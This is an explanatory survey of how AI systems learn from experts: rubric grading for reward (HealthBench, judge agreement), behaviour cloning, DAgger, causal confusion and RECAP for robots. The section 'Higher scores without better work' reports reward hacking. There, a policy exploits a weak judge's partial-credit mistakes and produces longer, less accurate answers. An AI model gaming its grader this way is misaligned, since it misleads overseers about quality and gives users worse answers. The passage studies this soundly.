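A rubric supplies the reasons that a choice leaves out. The expert lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid and says how much each item counts. A language model, usually called the judge, then checks answers against the list.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts write rubrics at Surge AI, a company that sells this kind of data. The expert reads several models' answers and restates in her own words what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginners' vocabulary would be useless to them, but a rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward it. The expert then tests every criterion on the judge. She grades an answer by hand, checks that the judge agrees,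 edits the answer so that the verdict should change, and checks that it does. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to specify that she meant the repetition of stressed initial consonants.

The simplest way to turn the verdicts into a reward is to take a weighted average. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, then

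$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues give a rubric for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic: how much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Suppose a short answer says to give 150 mEq, and explains that giving the full amount at once would be risky. A long answer repeats the patient's details, works through the formula and recommends all 780. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, a strict judge would grade them like this:

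| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full amount | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows how to reach 780, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
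| Interprets the blood results as severe | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 |

The safe answer wins narrowly. A careless judge might see the calculation in the long answer and credit the fourth criterion, overlooking the criterion's second half. The long answer, which contains the risky dose, would then score 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51, and win.

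Small differences like this matter because training compares answers with each other. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If a judge makes the same mistake over thousands of questions, the policy learns to exploit it.

### How well graders agree

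The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how language models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and 262 physicians took part in the project. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the responses.

OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether the same answer met the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The model grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75% depending on the kind of criterion. *ClinConsensus*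 (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports a similar match between its model judge and its physicians.

These figures cover only 34 general criteria that OpenAI applied to many conversations, and agreement on the thousands of more specific ones could be higher or lower. On the general criteria, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the main problem. More than 80% of the variation depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, but it is the weakness one would expect of answer querying, because the physicians couldn't ask for more information as they could in a consulting room.

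### Does rubric training improve the work?

Gunjal and colleagues compared several uses of expert material by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others:

| What the model learnt from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark out of ten, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
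| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert answers helped much more as a source of criteria than as text to imitate. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as rubrics that a model derived from reference answers, so an expert who has written a good answer may not need to write the criteria too. But HealthBench also uses rubrics to score answers, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing.

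Tests of a different kind are more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on unguided marks. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports gains on four reasoning tests unrelated to the training material. The largest gains, about eight percentage points, were on GPQA, where the untrained model had scored 24 to 25%. Guessing among four options would give the same result, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to handle the format.

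Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 900 expert-written tasks, mostly everyday office work such as business writing and scheduling. On new tasks of the same kind, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests of following instructions. Some of the largest gains were in long conversations, although it had trained only on single requests. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of twenty requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns. Their evidence comes from a single training run by a company with an interest in the result. *Autorubric* (2026) found smaller, statistically insignificant gains on another instruction-following test. Rubric training does seem to teach skills that carry over to other tests, at least for small models, but none of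 these results establishes that an expert would judge the work to be better.

### Higher scores without better work

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the score stops reflecting the quality of the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. Three leading models from different companies then re-marked the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

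With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end, then, the policy was not actually satisfying most of what it was learning to "satisfy". On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, and performance on HealthBench held up.

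Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (as in the bicarbonate example), implied something it should have stated, or was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. With the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without them, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness but lower on every other reported measure, by 0.85 points for accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. After training, the answers were nearly three times as long.

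The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing ten facts it should mention. Gunjal and colleagues had found the same difficulty. Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to their results, perhaps because the model that wrote the criteria could not anticipate which mistakes mattered.

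This experiment also has weaknesses. No doctor compared the two sets of answers. The models judging without rubrics were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down long answers that got several things wrong, which partly built in a preference for short answers. The training rubrics came from an automated collection and had not been tested in the way Mehta and colleagues describe. They looked for the same kind of decline in their own model and found none, but they inspected only a sample of answers. Physicians' rubrics seem less lopsided, but still enough to be a concern, since 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench rewards including something.

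Researchers have begun to propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This makes individual criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

### What experts are paid to write down

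Despite these problems, AI companies now buy expert grading on a large scale. Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes the work of Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who used to teach at Stanford and now writes and corrects medical answers for chatbots. She works through Mercor, which supplies AI companies with tens of thousands of experts in fields from law to wine. Experts in each field agree on a rubric and grade a model's answers against it, and the grades are used in training. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company pays its experts more than $1 million a day, and an analyst at the data firm PitchBook valued the market at $17 billion or more. Pay at Mercor averages $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and specialists in psychiatry can earn up to $350. The workers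 sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the grading improves the models.

At these prices, it matters that a rubric can be reused. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run made five passes through about 12,500 questions, with 16 answers to each question per pass, or about a million answers in total. A model with the rubrics could grade them all, which no team of doctors could have done. In *Autorubric*'s much smaller experiment, the judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps. A doctor who thinks a rubric's dose of 150 mEq is wrong can also find that line and change it, which isn't possible with a reward model trained on comparisons.

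The drawback of this openness is that a rubric contains only what someone managed to write down, and experts describing their own work leave out a good deal. Gunjal and colleagues' format narrows it further by requiring that every criterion be checkable on its own, without outside context or specialist knowledge, so that any judge can apply it. This helps keep grades consistent, but it excludes the cases where only an expert can see whether an answer is good. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier. Foody said the difficulty was that people disagree about what is funny.

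A comedian who could not write a criterion for a good joke could still pick the funnier of two. Comparisons can therefore capture some of the tacit judgement that rubrics miss, but each one provides only a fraction of a bit of information, mixed with everything else that influenced the choice. Rubric writers can recover some of what they would otherwise omit by reading real answers first, as the rubric writers in Mehta et al. do, because a bad answer can remind an expert of a requirement she would never have thought to state.

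Neither approach helps with what is missing from the text. Chiao told CNN that an experienced doctor develops a "gut feeling" from sitting with a patient and looking them in the eye, and sees something beyond the history, the lab results and the words. When she grades a chatbot's answer, she can read the text but can't observe a patient.

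## What does a demonstration teach, and where does it fall short?

A recording of a doctor at work shows what she did, in what order, and how long she waited between steps. It can include things she would never think to mention. The colorectal surgeons who described fewer than half of their decision points still had to make those decisions on camera.

Demonstrations also show when an expert chooses not to act, such as when a tutor waits before speaking. But the recording doesn't show the reasons for her choices, and it leaves out any part of the situation that the equipment didn't pick up.

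The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation.

### From pilots' logs to an autopilot

In an early example, *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log a person's actions. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, made two turns, lined up with the runway and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator recorded the change and the state of the aircraft, which produced about 90,000 records.

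A program then searched the records for rules that predicted each action from the aircraft's state. One pilot's rule for take-off amounted to pulling back on the stick, once the plane was moving, until the nose reached an elevation of 4. Because the controls acted with a delay, the nose usually rose to about 11, close to what the pilot himself achieved. Each pilot's autopilot had separate rules for four controls in each of seven stages of the flight, and it could fly the whole route.

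Some of the rules worked together although none referred to another. In a sharp turn, one rule banked the plane, and a second responded to the bank by pulling back on the stick, more firmly as the bank grew steeper. The log contained this coordination, which a pilot might have forgotten to mention.

The researchers still had to divide the flight into stages and write the code that switched between them. They also had to guess what each action was a response to. People take at least a second to react to something sudden, and pilots often act early because they anticipate where the plane will be, so the state at the moment of an action is probably not the state that prompted it. The researchers paired each action with the state a little earlier, but Bain and Sammut admit there is no way to know what the real stimulus was.

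### The cloning loss

Engineers now usually train a neural network instead of looking for rules, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Record $N$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, noting the situation $s_{i,t}$ and the expert's action $a_{i,t}$ at every step.
2. Treat each situation and action as a separate training example.
3. Adjust the network to make the expert's actions more probable.
4. Let the network act, and give it whatever situation its actions lead to.

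The third step minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{clone}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

This is the matching loss from the tutoring example, applied to every step of a lesson. Training a language model on a doctor's example answers is also behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, engineers often minimise the squared difference from the expert's number instead.

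The fourth step causes most of the difficulty. Every situation in the training data results from the expert's earlier actions, but once the network controls the actions, it encounters situations that result from its own behavior, including its mistakes.

### Why small mistakes can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how large the resulting loss can be in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, and $e_t$ is the chance that the clone departs from the expert at step $t$ in the situations the expert encounters. The average of $e_t$ over the task is $\varepsilon$.

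Until its first mistake, the clone faces the same situations as the expert, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that, it may be in situations that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. There are $T-t+1$ such steps, counting the mistake itself. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

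Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step of a 100-step task. If each mistake spoils only its own step, the clone spoils 1 step on average. If it never recovers from a mistake, every step from the first mistake onward is spoiled, and the average rises to about 37. Multiplying each step's 1% by the number of steps left and adding up the results gives about 50, which is too high because it counts further mistakes in attempts that the first mistake has already ruined.

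| Steps in the task | Cost if a mistake spoils one step | Cost if the clone never recovers | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 200 |

The last column describes an extreme case. A clone could get the first step wrong every time and be perfect in the other 99 situations that the expert encounters. Its average error would still be 1%, but it would fail at all 100 steps.

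Milder cases lie in between. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. A mistake throws off the later predictions until another mistake cancels it. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

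The cost also depends on how easy it is to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of at most $u$, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 5$ in the example above, this bound is 5. But $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations the clone gets into, and plain cloning has no data on those. Skilled people rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of getting out of it. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing data by asking the expert what she would do in the situations the clone has reached.

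### When a longer task is no harder to learn

The $T^2\varepsilon$ result takes the error rate at each step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how many demonstrations a clone needs, and their answer was more encouraging.

Let $\delta$ be the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a performance. If the total cost of a performance is at most $R$, the expected extra cost is at most $R\delta$. An error rate of 1% per step makes $\delta$ about 63% over 100 steps, which is why the earlier figures look so bad. But the error rate may fall as tasks get longer, because longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from.

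The logarithm in the loss matters here. Adding up $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over one demonstration gives the logarithm of the probability that the clone would choose all of the expert's actions in turn. Minimising the loss therefore makes whole performances match, which is what $\delta$ measures. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the extra cost is at most roughly

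$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{N},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner is choosing among. The length of the task does not appear. If all that matters is whether the pupil passes a final test, $R$ is 1 however long the lessons are. If every step can go wrong separately, $R$ equals $T$, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task and not to its square. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and expert, and on an Atari game the gap narrowed slightly.

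The result depends on demanding conditions. The learner has to be able to represent the expert's policy, so the recording has to include everything the expert responds to. A network trained on transcripts cannot represent the policy of a tutor who watches the pupil's face. The learner also has to use the same policy at every step. If it trained a separate network for each step, $\log |\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the task. If the expert varies her choices in the same situation, the gap generally shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations.

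Foster and colleagues also found that, without further assumptions about the policies, letting the learner question the expert as it goes cannot improve on this in the worst case. Suppose one lesson in a hundred involves a pupil with a rare misconception that calls for a different approach from the start. A machine that takes part in 100 lessons has about a 37% chance of never meeting such a pupil. Even if it asks the tutor what to do at every step, her answers will concern only the pupils who are there. A tutor could warn a human apprentice about pupils he has not met, but the expert in the mathematical model only says what she would do in the current situation. Interaction could still help a great deal in many ordinary tasks, because the result concerns only the worst case.

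### Why robots are harder than text

A language model can choose exactly the same word as the expert, but a robot can almost never match her steering angle exactly. If she turns the wheel 3.10 degrees and the clone turns it 3.11, the clone has technically departed from her policy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the guarantees for log-loss cloning require a kind of match that a learner cannot achieve when a consistent expert chooses from a continuous range, because the learner can at best come close to her choices.

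Whether that is good enough depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a robot arm moves an extra millimetre off course at every step. If each step also shrinks the existing deviation by a tenth, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, the first millimetre alone grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Control engineers call the first kind of system stable.

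Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning isn't always safe, even in stable systems. They constructed tasks in which the system is stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. If the clone is also smooth and predictable, its error when it acts can still be exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations.

In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy works in her own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then grow. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing and moving at random both caused larger errors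 at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and most robot tasks may well be easier. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the system is unstable, there are tasks in which no method of learning from the expert's demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error. They also show that plain cloning works when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, provided that the expert keeps the system stable.

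Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into practical advice. In a system that is stable when left alone, the clone can predict a short sequence of actions and carry them all out before it observes the system again. Roboticists already do this and call it action chunking. It helps because a clone that reacts at every step can amplify its own errors, while during a chunk those errors have time to die away.

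In less forgiving systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances while the expert is demonstrating, so that the recordings show how she gets back on course. They prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again. On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, large enough disturbances worked about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly, and on a simulated humanoid they were more reliable.

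Disturbing an expert's actions to see how she recovers is easy in a simulator and often possible with a robot arm, but it would be too dangerous during surgery. For work this risky, examples of recovery have to come from accidents, practice on models, or an expert who steps in when the machine goes wrong.

### Copying the wrong cue

A model trained to imitate an expert can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly and still have learnt the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking very well in the demonstrations. But when the network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

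The mistake can be hard to detect. Suppose a recording has 200 frames, the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row, and the light follows one frame behind. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames, the first braking frame and the first frame after the driver lets go. It is right 99% of the time, but a car that followed it would never brake for a pedestrian. More recordings of the same kind would not expose the problem, because the light would follow the brake in those too.

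de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to what the network could see. They did this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In principle the extra information should be harmless. In practice, the networks that had it needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never managed to. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better and yet played worse.

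De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given its car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied so widely that this comparison would be weak evidence on its own, but they cite two other driving projects in which information about the past also made cloning worse.

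The driving results suggest that the problem can arise without a conspicuous cue like a dashboard light. Experts tend to keep doing what they were just doing, so the previous action usually predicts the next one very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A cloned tutor could have it too. Tutors often explain an idea over several messages, so a network might learn to keep explaining because the last message was an explanation rather than because the pupil is still confused.

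Testing the clone on held-out demonstrations will not reveal the problem, because they contain the misleading cue too. Someone has to break the link between the cue and the action. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. With three inputs, for example, it contained eight candidate policies, one for each subset. They chose among the candidates by letting them act and seeing which scored best, or by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagreed most. The second approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger, because the expert only had to settle which inputs mattered.

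A later paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents*, targets the previous action specifically and does not need to let the clone act during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary a task's starting conditions, which engineers can usually choose. Without asking the expert anything, they can then identify inputs that the network should ignore. They applied the method to two simple simulated control tasks, so it is hard to say how well it would work with data such as classroom video, where nobody can easily list the possible cues.

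### Copying the expert's mistakes

A clone doesn't always inherit the expert's errors, even though the cloning loss treats whatever the expert did as correct. The pilots' logs used to build the 1992 autopilots were full of unnecessary movements, some due to inconsistency and others to a moment's inattention that the pilot then had to correct. But the rules derived from these logs flew the plane very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this the clean-up effect, and Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had reported it in a 1990 experiment.

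The effect came from pruning, which removes the parts of a rule that contribute little to its accuracy. If a pilot does the right thing in 90 out of 100 similar situations and makes a different slip in each of the other ten, a pruned rule keeps the right action and drops the slips. A neural network trained with the cloning loss would learn to give the right action a probability of about 0.9. It will be more consistent than the pilot if it always takes the most probable action, but if it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do, it will reproduce the slips about one time in ten.

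Clean-up removes only errors that are rare and scattered. If a pilot makes the same mistake in 60 of those 100 situations, the mistake is the most probable action, and more flights by the same pilot won't correct it. A tutor who routinely gives away the answer would pass on that habit in the same way.

Combining demonstrations from several experts does not necessarily help, because good experts can do the same task differently. Some pilots hold their altitude by adjusting the throttle and others by tilting the nose, so the researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot. A network trained to minimise squared error would tend to average such differences. If half of the drivers in a data set swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average is to drive straight into it.

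The researchers also used the simulator to clean up the pilots' rules. They pruned each rule little by little, testing it as they went, and stopped when the rule could no longer control the plane. So they used the outcome of the flight, as well as the match with the pilot, to decide how much of the log to keep. Pure imitation offers no such check, and the small model that Scarlatos and colleagues trained to match human tutors ended up with a lower rubric score than it started with.

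However heavily pruned, the autopilots could still fail completely in situations outside the range of their training data. Bain and Sammut thought this was because the rules did not represent goals. A rule to pull back on the stick at a certain point does not specify what the pilot was trying to achieve, so it does not help when the usual action stops working.

One remedy they describe was to go back to asking experts questions. In a method that Stirling developed in the 1990s, an operator estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each goal. A program used the estimates to work out what to do in many combinations of circumstances, including when a control had failed, and it successfully ran a simulated steel mill. The operator did not have to explain how he chose his actions, which experts do badly.

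## What do corrections add to demonstrations?

When an expert corrects a machine, she responds to a situation that the machine's actions have created and that seldom occurs in her own demonstrations. Suppose a barista lets a jug slip once in 1,000 drinks, and a robot trained on recordings of her lets it slip once in 20. She would have to make about 50,000 drinks to record 50 recoveries, but she could record as many by watching the robot attempt about 1,000 drinks and taking over whenever the jug slips.

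A correction adds a criticism, because it implies that what the machine was doing was wrong, or soon would be. A demonstration only shows one acceptable way to do the task and leaves open whether other ways would have worked. Methods for learning from corrections differ mainly in how they use this criticism and how far they trust what the expert did instead.

### Asking about the machine's own situations

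DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) uses only the expert's replacement actions:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the situations it gets into. (In early rounds the expert can keep control for part of the time.)
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier examples, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
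5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in tests.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ performs a task of $T$ steps, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. As before, $u$ is the most it can cost to recover from a mistake. After $N$ rounds, let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error of the single policy that best fits all the situations collected. Ross and colleagues proved that if $N$ is large enough (roughly in proportion to $uT$), at least one of the policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

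$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the length of the task.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. Over many rounds, a learner that keeps refitting to everything it has seen will do almost as well on average as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Each round tests a policy on the situations that policy creates, so at least one of these policies must do that well when it is in control.

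In the earlier 100-step example, the middle term is 5. If a mistake cannot be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the term rises to 100, which is no better than the worst case for cloning. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weak for a task such as surgery, where one wrong cut may decide the outcome. The error $\varepsilon_N$ may also be higher than a clone's error on demonstrations, because one policy has to handle both the situations the expert reaches and those the machine reaches. Foster and colleagues' worst-case result also means that questioning the expert does not help on some tasks.

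Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing video game, with a person supplying the correct steering. After 15 rounds, the policy no longer fell off the track. A policy trained by cloning kept falling off, no matter how many more laps the person demonstrated.

### Letting the expert decide when to step in

DAgger is still a form of answer querying, because the machine's behaviour determines the questions and the expert answers each one without controlling what happens next. This is awkward for physical skills. A driver judges how far to turn the wheel partly by feeling the car respond, and she loses that feedback when the machine is steering.

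In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019), where HG stands for "human-gated", the expert watches the machine work and takes over when she thinks it is getting into trouble. She brings it back to a safe situation and then returns control. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026) describes the usual way to train on the resulting data, which is to keep the segments the human controlled and discard the machine's own.

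Deciding when to take over is a skill that questions and answers leave out. A tutor who interrupts a machine's hint halfway through, for example, has judged that the pupil should not hear the rest. The record includes when she interrupted, even if she could not say why.

However, DAgger's guarantee does not hold under human gating. The proof requires the expert's answer in every situation the policy reaches, but a human-gated record has her answers only from the moments when she stepped in. If she misses a type of mistake, the record contains no corrections for it.

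### Recording who did what

A learner that sees the whole interaction may also learn the mistakes in it. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) studied this in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks learnt to find routes across 20-by-20 grids. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, each ordinary step lost 1, and each step into a hazardous cell lost 20.

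The "expert" was a planning program that knew where the hazards were, and the "novice" was one that ignored them. In the expert-only data, the expert walked every route alone. In the interaction data, the novice set off, and the expert took over if the novice spent two consecutive moves in hazardous cells. Yu and colleagues then tested the trained networks on three kinds of route:

| Test | Trained on the expert alone | Trained on the expert correcting the novice |
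|---|---|---|
| The direct route is safe | Generally did well | Generally did well |
| The direct route crosses a hazard | Generally avoided the hazard | Reached the goal but did not avoid the hazard |
| The route starts inside a hazard | Failed to produce a valid route | Often found a valid route, sometimes the best one |

Although no training route had begun inside a hazard, the corrections taught the networks how to get out of one, but not to avoid walking into one. In the interaction data, walking into a hazard was normal, and nothing marked it as the novice's mistake.

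Yu and colleagues then added a marker to the data wherever the novice or the expert started to act. They varied how many of the roughly 100,000 routes came from the expert alone. When only 500 did, networks trained with the markers found the best route around hazards 30% of the time on average, if the prompt included the expert's marker. Networks trained without markers almost never did, and they reproduced expert behaviour only about as often as it had appeared in training.

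Networks that had seen markers on every route failed completely when the prompt left the marker out, but marking only some of the routes made the networks less dependent on it. In another comparison, Yu and colleagues replaced the corrected routes with routes that the novice completed alone. The corrected routes were more useful when 5% or fewer of the routes came from the expert, but above that, both kinds worked equally well.

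These experts and novices were programs following fixed rules, whereas a human expert would not always step in after exactly two bad moves. Yu and colleagues say the findings still need testing on natural conversations. But unmarked mistakes should be a problem in any recording that mixes skilled and unskilled work, such as transcripts of a supervisor correcting a trainee tutor.

### RECAP: demonstrations, practice and corrections together

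The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a similar marker in RECAP, a training method it announced in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a paper named after the resulting vision-language-action model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$. Such models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks, followed by demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then attempts the task, sometimes fully autonomously and sometimes with an operator who watches and can take over by remote control. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.

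These labels give little information about which movements were responsible for the outcome. In a web article also called $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Physical Intelligence (2025) gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and fails later, when it tries to insert it. To find the actions that mattered, RECAP trains a second network, the value function $V(s)$, to predict how an attempt will go from situation $s$ onward. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ and failure adds a large penalty, so in a successful attempt the value is minus the number of steps left.

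RECAP then compares what happened over the next $N = 50$ steps with what the value function had predicted. The difference is called the advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to completion, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$. If the later prediction were 380, the advantage would be $-30$.

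An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts counted as positive. If $I_t$ is the label, the policy minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the labelled version. In practice, they simply removed the label from 30% of the examples. The policy thus learns from good and bad actions alike, but it also learns which is which. When the robot goes to work, the engineers always give it the positive label, much as Yu and colleagues prompted their networks with the expert's marker.

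RECAP labels every action in a correction as positive without using the value function, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Yet Amin and colleagues themselves write that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. The rescued attempts may also distort the value function. If an operator saves an attempt that the robot would have ruined, the value function can end up underestimating how serious the situation was.

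The results were good, and the mixture of data varied by task:

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result of training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by half; success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
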